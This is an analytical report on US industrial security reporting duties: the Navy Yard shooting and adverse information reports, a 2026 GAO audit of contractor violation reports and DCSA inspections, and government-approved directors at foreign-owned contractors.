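The FSO wanted the first two entries to keep Alexis out of the Newport center, and believed that the center's staff checked every visitor against the database each day. According to the U.S. Navy, they did not. A "debrief" is also a routine entry that companies make whenever an employee moves to work that does not need a clearance, and it conveys no concern about the person. Anyone reading his record in late August would have seen a technician leave one job and, two days later, become available for another.

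The FSO could therefore use the database to act on the company's worry about Alexis without disclosing it. If the database had required a reason for suspending his access, the company would have had to report him or leave him in place. Nobody at The Experts took back his government identity card, and on September 16 he used it to drive through the gate.

### Would a report have stopped him?

The two official reviews disagree about whether the contractors could have prevented the shooting. The Navy blamed both companies, concluding that the chain of events leading to the shooting "would have been interrupted" if they had followed procedure. It was more cautious about the government's own earlier failures, saying that the chain "may have" been interrupted if the government had handled those matters properly. The Department of Defense's *Internal Review of the Washington Navy Yard Shooting*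 (2013), published twelve days later, found it "unknown" whether a report from The Experts would have created an opportunity to prevent the attack. It noted that JPAS was designed to manage clearances, not to get help for a person in trouble.

The Defense Department's answer is the better supported. For the Navy's prediction to hold, officials would have had to receive the report, judge it properly and act on it within the 38 days between the meeting and the shooting. The government had handled Alexis's record poorly before. According to the Navy's findings, its adjudicators granted his clearance in 2008 without resolving the details of an arrest in Seattle that involved firing a gun in anger, or where his income had come from for four years. They then lost the record of their reasoning. The same system might not have acted quickly in 2013 on a report of strange phone calls.

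The Navy has a stronger case for a simpler remedy. It found that The Experts should also have told the commanders of the naval station and taken back Alexis's credentials. A base commander can bar someone without waiting for a ruling on the person's clearance. Under the present rule, a contractor whose employee is assigned to a government site must give the site's security contact a copy of any adverse information report. A copy would have warned Newport in August, but not necessarily the Navy Yard, where Alexis did not start until a month later.

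The Navy also benefited from placing most of the blame on others, although it criticized itself too. The Los Angeles Times' *Investigation says Navy Yard rampage could have been prevented* (2014) reported the investigation's finding that the Navy and the Pentagon had repeatedly failed to follow their own rules for monitoring Alexis, both as a sailor and as a contractor.

### What immunity left in place

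The court decided *Becker* 46 years before The Experts' managers met, so if fear of libel suits were the main obstacle to adverse information reports, contractors should have been filing them freely by then. The managers gave the quality of the evidence and Alexis's privacy as their reasons for not reporting. Immunity from defamation suits does not address the privacy concern, and it may not cover a report that turns out to rest on rumor.

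They may also have wanted to keep him working. Alexis was back on assignment within three days, and the company had told its customer only that he was unwell. HP Enterprise Services had been in a hurry for technicians the year before, when it let 28 of them, including Alexis, start before their criminal checks came back. But the evidence for this motive is circumstantial. A company that cared about an employee's privacy would also send a vague email about his health, and The Experts left itself a worker short in Newport when it pulled him off the job there in the middle of the night.

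The Navy squadron in which Alexis served from 2007 is a useful comparison because it had no contract to lose. Police arrested him for disorderly conduct in Georgia in 2008 and for firing a gun in Fort Worth in 2010. The squadron reported neither arrest to the Navy's clearance adjudicators. The U.S. Navy found that it should have reported both, even though prosecutors later dropped the charges. When the Pentagon's reviewers asked why his arrests and punishments were missing from the database, a Navy official replied, "We like to give people the benefit of the doubt."

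The Department of Defense heard similar explanations elsewhere. People were reluctant to report someone they knew, or to "ruin a career" over something that might be minor or isolated. The reviewers thought this reluctance was as common across government as among contractors, though they called their evidence anecdotal. It suggests that a company with no financial interest in an employee would still hesitate to report him. But nobody compared how often contractors and military units reported similar conduct, so the evidence doesn't rule out that money also makes a difference.

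Ignorance of the rule, which immunity does not correct, also played a part. Investigators asked HP Enterprise Services' FSO whether its employees should have reported what they saw in Newport. The FSO was at first unsure, then decided that they did not have to if they thought it was a one-time event. The Navy's report calls this "incorrect." The company soon replaced that FSO, and the manager who took over conceded in a letter that the information had raised serious questions about Alexis's state of mind.

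### Rumor and adverse information

The Experts' managers took their reason for not reporting Alexis from the government's own ban on reporting "rumor or innuendo", but the ban fits their evidence poorly. Alexis himself had described the voices and the machine to two of their employees. The hotel clerk had read from a written log, and Alexis's mother was speaking about her own son. The managers could have reported Alexis's claim that three people were following him without believing it.

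Philco had much weaker evidence in 1962 than the company that did not report. Its information began with a former employee who had a grudge, and by the two men's account the internal inquiry had cleared them. Philco reported anyway, because a *suspected* compromise was enough. The difference between the two reporting duties partly explains why only Philco reported. A contractor can investigate whether classified documents are where they should be, but most managers have no training in judging whether a colleague's behavior shows that he cannot be trusted.

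Section 117.8 does not define rumor. A workable test would be whether the company can say who saw or heard the conduct and when. On that test, a complaint that "everyone knows he drinks" is rumor, while a supervisor's statement that he smelled of alcohol at nine on Monday morning is not, even if the smell turns out to have an innocent explanation. The contractor would pass on the observation and leave the conclusion to the adjudicators. This test is not in the rule, however, and a cautious lawyer could read "innuendo" to cover any report that invites the government to infer an undiagnosed illness.

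Later guidance has made the duty more concrete. In its 2021 letter to contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency told them to base adverse information reports on the 13 guidelines that adjudicators use to decide clearances. For mental health, it also lists specific matters for cleared employees to report:

- a court or agency finding that the person is mentally incompetent, or an order to see a mental health professional
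- hospitalization for a mental health condition
- a diagnosis of one of seven disorders, including schizophrenia and delusional disorder
- stopping or changing prescribed treatment for one of those disorders without consulting a doctor
- any condition that the employee feels substantially harms his or her judgment, reliability or trustworthiness

As far as The Experts knew in August 2013, none of these applied to Alexis. No court had issued an order about him, and the company knew of no diagnosis. He thought his persecutors were real, so he was unlikely to report a problem with his own judgment. Later that month he went to two veterans' emergency rooms, where he complained only of insomnia and denied any thoughts of harming others.

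An FSO who treated the list as complete would therefore have made the same decision as The Experts. The list is not complete, since the rule's broader definition of adverse information and Directive 3 could both cover behavior like his. But people who fear ruining a career tend to look for a reason not to report, and they can find one in a list of court orders and diagnoses. The list was presumably written to stop employers from reporting employees for seeing a therapist, which is also a real danger, but a list that protects them will miss some people who are ill and have never seen a doctor.

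### The reported employee

For most people who are reported, the likely danger is losing their livelihood. Becker and Taglia lost their jobs while the Defense Department was still considering their cases. Even if it had cleared them completely a year later, they would have been out of work for that year. The harm comes from the suspension, and a company that cannot use an uncleared worker has little reason to wait for the result.

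Final refusals are uncommon. The Defense Department reported that it made about 850,000 clearance decisions in fiscal year 2013 and denied or revoked 10,500 clearances, or 1.2 percent. Those figures include routine applications, though, and do not separately count employees who lost their clearances after an employer's report or who lost their jobs while waiting for a decision.

Courts offer little help to an employee who thinks the government wrongly decided a clearance case. In the leading case, *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), Thomas Egan lost his job at a Navy submarine facility after the Navy denied him a clearance. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal workers' appeals could not review the merits of the denial. Judges have generally declined to review the merits of such decisions since, although they will consider whether an agency followed its own procedures.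 The main remedy is an administrative hearing, which the judges in *Becker* cited when they barred the libel suit. A hearing can restore a clearance, but it does not make the employer compensate the employee for a false report, and the judges left open whether it was an adequate remedy.

The combination of *Becker* and *Egan* matters most when the employer is lying. A manager who wants to get rid of an engineer for complaining about safety could file a report questioning the engineer's reliability. The report could lead to the suspension of the engineer's access, and the company could then dismiss the engineer for lacking it. Under *Becker*, a libel suit fails even if the manager acted out of malice, and under *Egan*, a judge will probably not reconsider the suspension. The engineer might have a claim under the laws against reprisals, but would have to prove the motive. Section 117.8 does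 not require the company to tell the engineer about the report or listen to a reply, as Philco did. The regulations also allow contractors to mark information as submitted in confidence, and the government may then withhold the identity of a source to whom it has promised secrecy.

A manager who did this would run some risk, because knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime. But prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, and a statement such as "I had concerns about his reliability" is very hard to prove false.

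In a related case, a man named Kolakowski settled a complaint against MITRE, a nonprofit government contractor, which promised in the settlement not to retaliate against him. He later applied to the FBI, which interviewed three of his former supervisors. He sued over what they said, alleging defamation and retaliation. *No Defamation Liability for Statements Made to FBI During Background Check*, a post on the law firm blog Virginia Defamation Lawyer, recounts that the defendants claimed absolute immunity, citing *Mangold* as precedent. *Mangold* covers people answering an investigator's questions, as the supervisors were, so the immunity would be the same whether they were honest or vindictive.

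Nobody has published a count of bad-faith reports. Counting them would be difficult because employees often cannot see the reports and employers will not admit to bad faith. Warren's 1967 objection therefore remains unanswered. A qualified privilege might deter some malicious reports and would make some honest FSOs more hesitant, but there is no evidence on which effect would be larger.

### Checking records without the employer

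In 2013 the government reinvestigated people with Secret clearances every ten years. Alexis's last investigation had ended in August 2007, so his next was not due until 2017. In the meantime, the government depended on supervisors and colleagues to report adverse information. The Pentagon had an automated system that could check criminal, financial and other records on request. It could check at most 100,000 people a year, while about 2.5 million had access to classified information.

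The Department of Defense recommended a program that would continuously check everyone with a clearance. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel included it in his own recommendations, and Navy Secretary Ray Mabus promised to carry them out as quickly as possible, according to DVIDS's *Hagel Details New Security Actions After Navy Yard Shooting*. Continuous vetting, as it is now called, runs automated checks for as long as a person holds a clearance. DCSA can learn of an arrest or a large unpaid debt even if the employer doesn't report it or never finds out.

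Alerts about arrests would probably have made a difference with Alexis in 2008 and 2010. His arrests were in police records, and an alert would have reached the adjudicators whether or not his squadron wanted to give him the benefit of the doubt. Alerts also make it harder for an employer to protect a valued worker by staying silent about an arrest. An FSO has less to argue about with management when the government is likely to learn of the arrest anyway.

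In August 2013, police in Newport dealt with Alexis several times but did not arrest him. A check of criminal and financial records would have missed the rest of the evidence, which consisted of phone calls, a hotel log, a conversation in a colleague's room and what his mother said. The Pentagon's reviewers wanted a center where specialists in mental health, law enforcement and security could assess such behavior together, and a way to report it that people would not see as a punishment. DCSA's 2021 letter still directs contractors to enter psychological concerns as incident reports in the database used to manage clearances. Automated checks have taken over part of the employer's job, mainly for arrests and debts, where it is easy to tell what must be reported. The government still learns of unrecorded behavior, such as the behavior The Experts dismissed as rumor, only if someone who has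 seen it decides to report it.

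## Security violation reports and the 2026 federal audit

When an engineer puts a classified file on the wrong computer, DCSA usually learns of it from the engineer's employer, which has to report its own failure to the agency that inspects it. Continuous vetting can alert DCSA to an engineer's arrest, but not to this kind of mistake. *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for Congress, gives recent figures on employers' reports of such mistakes and on the inspections that should catch what employers leave out.

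### An email on the wrong network

A hypothetical case shows how such a report comes about. On a Thursday evening, an engineer at a radar parts company emails a test report to four colleagues over the company's unclassified network. One table gives a detection range that the government classifies as Secret. On Friday morning, a colleague recognizes the figure as classified and tells the FSO.

Under the eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*, the company must immediately begin a preliminary inquiry to establish what happened and confirm that the information is classified. Confirming this can take some work, since the government may have declassified the figure, or the engineer may have rounded it so much that it no longer reveals anything classified. The FSO compares the table with the contract's classification guidance and finds that the figure is still Secret.

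She then works out who could have seen it. All four colleagues hold Secret clearances, but two of the company's network administrators, who can open any mailbox, do not. An outside firm also keeps nightly backups of the email server. The FSO has no evidence that anyone without a clearance read the table, but she cannot rule it out. She concludes that this is a suspected compromise, and the company promptly sends DCSA an initial report.

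Because § 117.8 does not specify how much doubt makes a compromise "suspected", a manager who wanted to avoid the report could argue that four cleared people received the email, all of them have deleted it, and the administrators had no reason to look. If the FSO accepted this argument, DCSA would probably never hear about the email.

The company would still have duties under paragraph (e) of the section. It must track employees' violations to spot patterns of carelessness or a possible insider threat, and it must apply a graduated scale of discipline. Paragraph (e) also calls for a final report to DCSA on the employee's culpability. This probably means the final report that paragraph (d) requires after a compromise. Read alone, the wording could also cover a violation that compromised nothing, but then companies would have to write to DCSA about even minor violations, such as an unlocked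 drawer.

In the invented case, the investigation takes three weeks. The engineer had typed the figure from memory, believing it was unclassified. The tracking system shows he made a similar mistake 14 months earlier. The final report gives his full name and Social Security number, the earlier incident, the written warning he received, and the filter the company has added to its email system. It also explains why the FSO still considers a compromise possible.

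The FSO finds negligence and rules out deliberate disregard of the rules. Given the earlier mistake, the violation is arguably also part of a pattern of carelessness. Finding such a pattern could matter a good deal to the engineer because DCSA also decides clearances. It absorbed the Defense Department's adjudication office in 2019.

DCSA informs the government customer, so the company cannot keep the incident between itself and its inspector. The investigation may also be uncomfortable for the FSO. If the engineer missed his annual security briefing and she was responsible for giving it, she is investigating a mistake she helped to cause.

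### How GAO carried out the audit

A House report on the 2024 defense bill called for the audit, which ran from October 2024 to April 2026. GAO took its figures on violations from September 2025 data in a spreadsheet that DCSA headquarters sends to field staff every two weeks. It interviewed DCSA about how the agency keeps the data accurate and judged the data reliable enough to use.

GAO also held 12 focus groups in April and May 2025 with 80 of DCSA's field staff, about a quarter of the regional workforce. Each of the four regions had one group of industrial security representatives, one of computer security specialists and counterintelligence agents, and one of managers. Industrial security representatives inspect companies and receive their violation reports. GAO invited every manager and selected the other participants at random from more and less experienced staff. It counted a group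 as raising a point if at least one person in the group did.

None of the focus groups consisted of FSOs. GAO interviewed industry representatives from the program's advisory committee, but it reported only their views on DCSA's data system. The audit therefore describes contractors mostly from their inspectors' perspective. The inspectors also had an interest in the result, since all 12 focus groups raised the need for more staff.

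### Violations and vulnerabilities

DCSA's records listed 815 security violations that were open at some time in fiscal year 2025. The counts below are calculated from the percentages GAO published for each type.

| Type of violation | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Data spill (classified information on an unclassified system) | 58.9% | 480 |
| Improper storage | 11.5% | 94 |
| Access breach or unauthorized disclosure | 6.5% | 53 |
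| Physical loss | 6.3% | 51 |
| Improper physical transfer | 5.6% | 46 |
| Other, or not yet determined | 11.2% | 91 |

The engineer's email would be a data spill. Spills may have the highest count in the table simply because people send emails far more often than they carry documents. They are also hard to hide, because an email leaves copies in several mailboxes and any recipient can report it, including a customer or another contractor. When someone loses a single page, that person may be the only one who knows. Losses could therefore be more underreported than spills, though the audit provides no way to check.

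GAO says contractors reported most of the violations but does not give an exact share. The contractors' share of known violations depends on both how candid companies are and how hard inspectors look. A high share could mean that companies are honest about their failures, but it could also result from companies hiding many violations that DCSA rarely discovers.

The total is small compared with the roughly 30,000 suspicious contact reports that DCSA receives each year, and it amounts to one violation for every 15 cleared facilities. That average is a little misleading, because about 8,000 of the roughly 12,500 facilities keep no classified material or classified computer systems on site. Their employees work with classified information at government offices or at other contractors. These facilities can still cause a spill, but they have no safes for classified material that someone could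 leave open. Among the other 4,500 or so facilities, the rate is about one violation for every five or six.

By the end of September 2025, DCSA and the companies had closed 576 of the 815 cases, an average of 67 days after the first report. About 60 percent of the closed cases took 60 days or less, and two took more than 500. The other 239 cases had already been open for about 101 days on average, so the average for all 815 will be higher than 67 days once they close.

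A security vulnerability is a weakness in a company's security program that breaks the NISPOM rule and that someone could exploit to reach classified information. Unlike a violation, it can exist before anything has gone wrong. Inspectors usually find vulnerabilities during security reviews. In September 2025, 1,032 were open, and the largest groups concerned security procedures (231), training and briefings (204) and decisions about who gets access (162). Another 137, or 13 percent, concerned reporting.

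Those 137 are the closest the audit comes to measuring whether companies report what they should. They include missing reports on employees and suspicious contacts, missing culpability reports, and failures to set up a procedure for telling staff what to report. GAO does not separate these, so a company that concealed a compromise might count the same as one that forgot to brief a new employee.

Dividing the 137 by the year's 4,634 security reviews gives 3 percent, but this is not a reliable estimate of the share of companies that fail to report. The 137 were the cases still open on one day in September, so they exclude every lapse that companies had corrected by then. DCSA also uses a scoring tool with 17 indicators of risk to decide which facilities to review first, rather than choosing at random, so the facilities it visits may be better or worse at reporting than the rest.

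Calculating a compliance rate would require knowing how many violations happened, including those that companies concealed or never noticed. DCSA estimated the number of undiscovered violations in a 2023 request for more staff, but GAO describes the estimates as projections and does not print them. The audit also does not show whether 815 is high or low for a year, since it gives no earlier totals and DCSA told GAO that it does not compile an annual report on trends.

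### How often inspectors come

Defense Department policy sets a baseline of one security review every 12 months for facilities that hold classified material or operate under a foreign-ownership agreement, and one every 18 months for other facilities. DCSA may adjust these intervals according to risk. In recent years, it has fallen far short of the baseline.

| Fiscal year | Reviews completed | Share of about 12,500 facilities |
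|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 49 | Under 1% |
| 2022 | 2,775 | 22% |
| 2023 | 3,618 | 29% |
| 2024 | 4,692 | 38% |
| 2025 | 4,634 | 37% |

The figures for 2021 and 2022 are low because DCSA monitored many companies remotely during the pandemic, without a formal review. At the 2025 pace, it would take about two years and eight months to review every facility once.

GAO states on its website that DCSA conducts "less than 40%" of its required inspections, but does not give a year. The claim fits 2023, when 9,611 facilities were due for review and DCSA completed 38 percent of that number. If as many were due in 2025, DCSA completed about 48 percent that year.

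Late reviews matter because problems build up between visits. DCSA officials told GAO that for every year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities. Participants in ten of the 12 focus groups also thought that long gaps increased risk. This is plausible, since a mistake that an inspector would have caught in the first year is still there in the third, along with newer ones. The size of the effect is less certain. If the number of vulnerabilities grew by that factor every year, a facility three years overdue would have between 3 and 16 times as many as one reviewed on time. GAO does not describe the data behind the officials' estimate, and facilities that DCSA leaves until last probably differ from those it visits first.

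The shortage of inspectors is easier to document. DCSA had 329 industrial security staff in the field in 2025, only ten more than in 2021 and about one for every 38 facilities. In 2023 it told the Pentagon that it could properly oversee only 25 to 30 percent of cleared industry. It proposed three levels of investment, the largest of which would have added 436 people. By September 2025, the Pentagon office that supervises DCSA had adopted none of them. Officials there said DCSA had not adequately linked the request to policy requirements.

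DCSA had already tried to reduce the load on its field staff by creating a national center in 2019 to oversee lower-risk facilities with no classified material on site. The center is responsible for about 5,000 facilities, or 40 percent of those in the program. In June 2025 it had 11 civil servants and 47 contractor staff, and it conducted 100 remote reviews that fiscal year.

Participants in all 12 focus groups criticized the center. One inspector said of its facilities that "every one of them is a mess" when field staff take them over. Field staff may see an unrepresentative sample, since facilities with problems are more likely to come back to them, and they have to fix those problems. But the center's leaders also said they had too few people for the work. Owners of small cleared companies overseen by the center have had little reason to expect an inspection.

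### Self-inspections and part-time FSOs

Between reviews, the government relies on each company to inspect itself once a year. Field staff in six focus groups said a poor self-inspection usually meant they would find problems. Some companies had "pencil whipped" theirs, ticking the boxes without checking anything. One participant had seen large, complex facilities report no problems, which he or she thought impossible.

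A dishonest company has a reason to do this, because DCSA reads the written results at its next review. But another participant blamed inexperienced staff as well as box-ticking. An FSO who does not know what a proper access record looks like will not notice that the company's records are wrong. The senior management official then signs the annual certificate in good faith, and the government receives the same assurance it would get from a careful company.

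Participants in seven groups named the quality and dedication of a company's security staff as a major risk factor. One said that a very good program could collapse within a year because the staff changed. Another described a company owner, also its FSO, who stood up and said, "I don't have time for this. I'm an engineer."

If an owner who is also the FSO had sent the email in the hypothetical case, he would have to investigate his own message, decide whether he suspected a compromise, choose his own punishment from a scale he wrote, and tell DCSA whether he had been negligent. Nothing in § 117.8 assigns the inquiry to someone else when the FSO is at fault.

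Insider threat programs had similar weaknesses. Participants in six groups said that many companies had the documents for a program but did little to carry it out. When an inspector asked a company of five people about its program, someone replied, "Well, we look at each other and that's it." Watching each other may be close to all that five people can do, since they would notice a colleague's strange behavior before monitoring software detected it, but it offers no protection if the owner is the one behaving strangely.

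These remarks show that the problems exist, but not how common they are. GAO chose the quotations to illustrate themes and did not count how many FSOs own their companies or do the job part-time. Nobody has shown that part-time FSOs report fewer violations per employee than full-time ones, although the inspectors plainly expect it.

### What a company risks by reporting itself

A violation report leads to an investigation and an awkward conversation between the company and its customer. Any further consequences depend on DCSA, which can lower the company's security rating or act against its clearance.

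At the end of a review, DCSA rates the company superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. DCSA's *Intro to the Security Rating Score* describes the point system the agency adopted in October 2024. A company must first be in "general conformity" with the NISPOM rule, meaning the review found no critical vulnerability, no serious vulnerability that runs through the whole program, and no serious security issue. Serious but isolated vulnerabilities are acceptable only at facilities that store classified material, which may have one, or two if they also have classified computer systems.

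A company in general conformity starts with 100 points and can earn up to 60 more. It needs 131 for a commendable rating and 151 for a superior one. A company that falls short of general conformity receives 90, 70 or 50 points, for a rating of satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory, and good work in other areas cannot raise that rating to commendable.

The earlier criteria in DCSA's *Security Review and Ratings* required a company rated superior to promptly disclose any vulnerability identified since its last review and to finish the new review with almost no findings. A company could therefore keep the top rating if it found, reported and fixed a weakness, but could lose the rating if it left the same weakness for the inspector to find. The present system still depends heavily on the findings of the review, so fixing a problem early should still help. But a company can do that without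 reporting the problem, which would then be unlikely to affect its rating.

A low rating mainly brings more attention from DCSA. According to GAO, DCSA should return for a compliance review within 30 days of an unsatisfactory rating and within 120 days of a marginal one. Companies rated satisfactory or better only have to tell DCSA in writing how they have dealt with its findings.

Invalidation and revocation of a company's clearance are the sanctions that could really hurt it. DCSA can invalidate a clearance as an interim step, which gives the company a chance to correct the problem before it faces revocation. The radar company's single spill, which it reported promptly and followed with a new email filter, would be weak grounds for either. Concealing the spill would be much better evidence that the company was unwilling to protect secrets.

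In theory, then, a company with a minor violation should report it. A company has less reason to report a violation that reveals a problem it cannot afford to fix, such as a network that needs replacing or an FSO with no time for the job. Reporting could start the process that ends in invalidation, while if the company stays silent, the problem might go unnoticed until the next review, which could be years away.

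Knowing how often DCSA uses either sanction would help an FSO argue the point with management. GAO explains both sanctions but does not say how often DCSA imposes them or whether any of the 576 closed violations led to one. If invalidations after self-reports are very rare, publishing the number could reassure companies that are afraid to report. Publishing the same figure for companies that DCSA caught concealing violations would show them the risk of not reporting.

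### DCSA's response

GAO examined the program in 2018, when DCSA's predecessor was testing a new approach to oversight. GAO made one recommendation, which the government has since addressed. The shortage of inspectors persisted, and DCSA described it as an "enduring challenge" in the 2026 audit.

The 2026 audit made four recommendations: better tools for analyzing regional risks, a plan to address the staff shortage, a full assessment of the national center, and more consultation on a new data system. It did not recommend that DCSA measure how much contractors leave unreported. The Defense Department agreed to all four recommendations and sent GAO its plans in August 2026. GAO still lists them all as open.

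The department reported that it had merged two industrial security organizations under one layer of management and reassigned some DCSA personnel to industrial security. An independent analysis had also validated the national center's processes. The department aims to finish the regional tools and the center work by December 2026, and the staffing plan by the end of September 2027. DCSA had planned 800 to 1,200 remote reviews of lower-risk facilities for fiscal year 2026. These would raise the number of reviews, but eight focus groups stressed how much inspectors find only by visiting a site.

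On May 20, 2026, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency also sent contractors a new industrial security letter on insider threats. A month earlier, GAO had published the inspectors' complaints about insider threat programs that exist only on paper, but it had made no recommendation on the subject. These letters clarify existing requirements and do not have the force of law.

The department also plans to change how often facilities are due for review. That could be sensible, because a yearly visit to an office with no classified material may be a poor use of an inspector's time. It would also raise the coverage figures without any more inspections. About two-thirds of facilities are now due every 18 months. If the department extended that to three years, about 2,800 fewer reviews would be due each year, and DCSA could meet about 68 percent of its requirement instead of 48 percent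 with the same 4,634 reviews.

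## Foreign-owned contractors and their government-approved directors

Foreign ownership can begin when a company's owners or managers sell shares, borrow abroad or consider a takeover offer. None of this is misconduct, but the company must report it to DCSA, and the report can lead to a halt in its classified work. If the government lets a foreign owner stay, it often requires the company to appoint directors approved by the government. These directors have their own duty to report to DCSA, and the chairman of their security committee can block the removal of an FSO.

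### Reporting foreign interests

A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power to decide matters of the company's management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm the company's work on a classified contract. This definition, in § 117.11 of the eCFR, applies even if the foreign interest has never used that power.

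A company that applies for a clearance declares its foreign ties on the SF 328, or Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests. These ties include foreign holdings of its stock, contracts with foreign persons, and board members who are not US citizens. A cleared company must send an updated form if its answers change materially. If a company answers "yes" to a question, DCSA judges how much risk the tie creates and what to do about it.

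Section 117.8 of the eCFR requires a contractor to report in writing when it enters discussions that "may reasonably lead to effective ownership or control by a foreign interest". Once negotiations over a foreign merger or takeover begin, Section 117.11 also requires the contractor to name the potential buyer, describe the type of deal and submit a plan for limiting the buyer's influence.

Suppose the head of a Norwegian electronics group asks the chief executive of an American radar company over dinner whether its owners would ever sell. That conversation probably doesn't count as a negotiation, but a second meeting about the price probably does, and the company would then owe DCSA a report. At that point most of its staff, possibly including the FSO, would not know about the deal. An FSO can learn about a data spill from any employee who received the email, but usually learns about a possible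 sale only if the executives choose to mention it.

The rule gives contractors some reason to report early. A contractor can keep its clearance while it negotiates safeguards with DCSA in good faith, provided nothing suggests that classified information is at risk. DCSA invalidates the clearance if the contractor cannot or will not agree to safeguards, and revokes it if no safeguards would be enough.

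A foreign takeover is also hard to conceal because the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign acquisitions of American businesses. If a company in such a deal has not reported to DCSA as required, DCSA can recommend that the committee open a full investigation. The committee is less likely to notice a foreign loan or a new foreign board member, so DCSA depends more on the company to report these.

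### What GAO found in 2005

In July 2005, GAO published an audit of how well the Defense Security Service (DSS), DCSA's predecessor, oversaw contractors with foreign ties. DSS then had about 221 industrial security representatives for more than 11,000 facilities. The auditors visited nine of its 25 field offices, examined the case files of 27 contractors and visited eight of them. They did not choose the 27 at random, so the results do not show how common any problem was.

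The audit describes three foreign ties that DSS learned about late. It also describes two cases in which a contractor kept working for months without safeguards after a foreign acquisition.

| Event | Delay | How DSS found out |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor gave a subcontract to a foreign entity | 21 months before DSS knew | The contractor reported it |
| A contractor hired a foreign national as its president | 9 months before DSS knew | An inspector saw it on the company's website |
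| A foreign national joined a contractor's board | 15 months before DSS knew | GAO discovered it during the audit |
| A foreign entity acquired a contractor | At least 6 months without safeguards | The contractor's officials said they had reported it |
| A foreign buyer acquired another contractor | 2 months without safeguards | Not stated |

In two of the first three cases, DSS found out only because someone else looked into the contractor. One of those contractors had named its foreign president on its own website, which suggests it was not trying to hide him. It may not have known that it had to report him, or not have thought about it. In its audit, GAO does not say whether any of the companies concealed a foreign tie on purpose, or mention any prosecution, fine or settlement in the five cases.

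The six-month delay had a different cause. The company said it had told DSS about its new owner and DSS had let it continue operating. If that is right, better reporting would not have helped. The manual in force at the time required DSS to suspend the clearance of a contractor in this position until safeguards were in place, but officials at both acquired companies said DSS had not suspended theirs.

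DSS was better at examining the foreign ties that contractors declared than at finding those they left out. When a contractor declared a tie, an inspector had to collect corporate documents, verify the details and send the more serious cases to headquarters. If a contractor declared none, DSS filed the certificate, so a false answer led to no investigation unless an inspector happened to notice something.

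Inspectors were also poorly equipped to notice problems. DSS did not require them to have legal or financial training, although the work could involve tracing shareholdings through several companies or reading loan agreements. Field offices had no access to a commercial database of company records such as Dun and Bradstreet's. Inspectors in some offices had handled few or no foreign ownership cases.

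DSS could not measure late reporting either. The manual set no deadline for reporting a change, and the certificate had no space for the date of the change. Field staff told GAO that some contractors reported changes as they occurred and others months later, "if at all". Headquarters also did not know how many contractors were operating under safeguards, because the field offices kept three of the six types of agreement only in paper files.

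GAO made eight recommendations, including clearer rules on when to report and a record of when each foreign transaction took place. The Defense Department rejected seven and partly accepted one. It argued that knowing the dates would not help protect classified information, and that less than 3 percent of its roughly 12,000 cleared companies had foreign ownership safeguards. GAO replied that it was unclear how the department could know this, since DSS did not collect the figures.

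The department was partly right about the dates. A date on a certificate could show that a company had reported late, but it could not expose a company that had not reported at all. The dates would still have shown DSS whether delays of 9 or 21 months were rare or routine, and which companies to watch.

### Changes since the audit

By 2018, DSS had strengthened its process for identifying contractors with potential foreign influence, according to GAO's *Protecting Classified Information* (2018). The Department of Defense (2014) had also issued a rule on how it would evaluate and limit the foreign interests that companies report. The department's manual for government staff, *National Industrial Security Program* (2014, revised 2021), set out procedures for foreign ownership cases.

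The rule on suspending clearances is now more lenient. In 2005, officials in some field offices told GAO that they rarely suspended a contractor that was acting in good faith and had submitted a plan, while others said they would suspend it as soon as they learned of the problem. The present rule allows the first approach, which had conflicted with the manual. A company now risks less by being honest, but a foreign owner can be in place for some time before any safeguards are.

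GAO's first recommendation, on when to report, is at best partly met, because § 117.8 still sets no deadline and leaves the details to DCSA's guidance.

DCSA may also now depend less on what companies choose to declare. It added 42 people to its industrial security headquarters in fiscal year 2025, partly because Congress had expanded its duty to vet companies, according to GAO's 2026 audit. The audit does not say whether the new staff have found any foreign ties that contractors had not declared.

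### Keeping the owner at a distance

The safeguards depend on how much power the foreign owner has. If the owner has no right to a seat on the board, a board resolution may be enough. The directors identify the owner, certify that it will not have unauthorized access to classified information, and confirm each year that the resolution is still effective. For owners with more power, § 117.11 provides for stronger agreements.

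| Agreement | Foreign owner | Owner's role on the board | Limits on classified access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security control agreement | Has a right to a board seat but not effective control | May be represented; at least one outside director is also required | None |
| Special security agreement | Effectively owns or controls the company | May be represented, but not by a majority | Top Secret and some other sensitive information generally requires a finding that access is consistent with national security interests |
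| Proxy agreement or voting trust | Usually a majority owner | None; approved US citizens vote its shares | None |

A foreign owner has to choose between influence over the company and access to the most sensitive contracts. Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps a voice in running the company, but the company may lose some of those contracts. Under a proxy agreement, the company can compete for any classified contract, but the owner becomes little more than a beneficiary, with a veto over a few major decisions such as a merger, a bankruptcy filing or the sale of the business.

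According to DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, a company under a special security agreement has three outside directors, who are cleared US citizens. One or two cleared company officers and one or two uncleared directors who represent the investor also sit on the board. A company under a proxy agreement has three proxy holders. Outside directors and proxy holders must live in the United States and normally have no previous involvement with the company, its affiliates or the owner.

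The outside directors or proxy holders, together with any cleared officers on the board, form a permanent government security committee. The owner's uncleared representatives are not members. The committee must ensure that the company protects its classified information and that violations are promptly investigated and reported to the authorities.

### Who can appoint and remove them

DCSA's template *Proxy Agreement* lets the foreign shareholder choose the first proxy holder nominees, but none can take office until DCSA approves. After that, the shareholder may not even suggest a name. When a proxy holder leaves, the remaining ones nominate a successor. The shareholder may veto a nominee without giving a reason, but if it vetoes three in a row, the third takes the post with DCSA's approval unless the shareholder appeals to the agency for reasonable cause.

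The shareholder may remove a proxy holder for gross negligence or willful misconduct, but must give DCSA at least 20 days' notice, and the removal takes effect only once there is a qualified successor. The shareholder can also ask to remove a proxy holder who has violated the agreement or failed to protect the shareholder's legitimate economic interests, but DCSA alone decides whether to allow it. Reporting the shareholder to the government is not a ground for removal.

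Under the template, the proxy holders negotiate their pay with the shareholder at the outset and the company pays it, but nobody may change the terms while they serve. The shareholder therefore cannot cut the pay of a proxy holder who has reported the shareholder, or raise the pay of one who stays quiet. The company and the shareholder must also cover the proxy holders' legal costs and liabilities for their work, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct.

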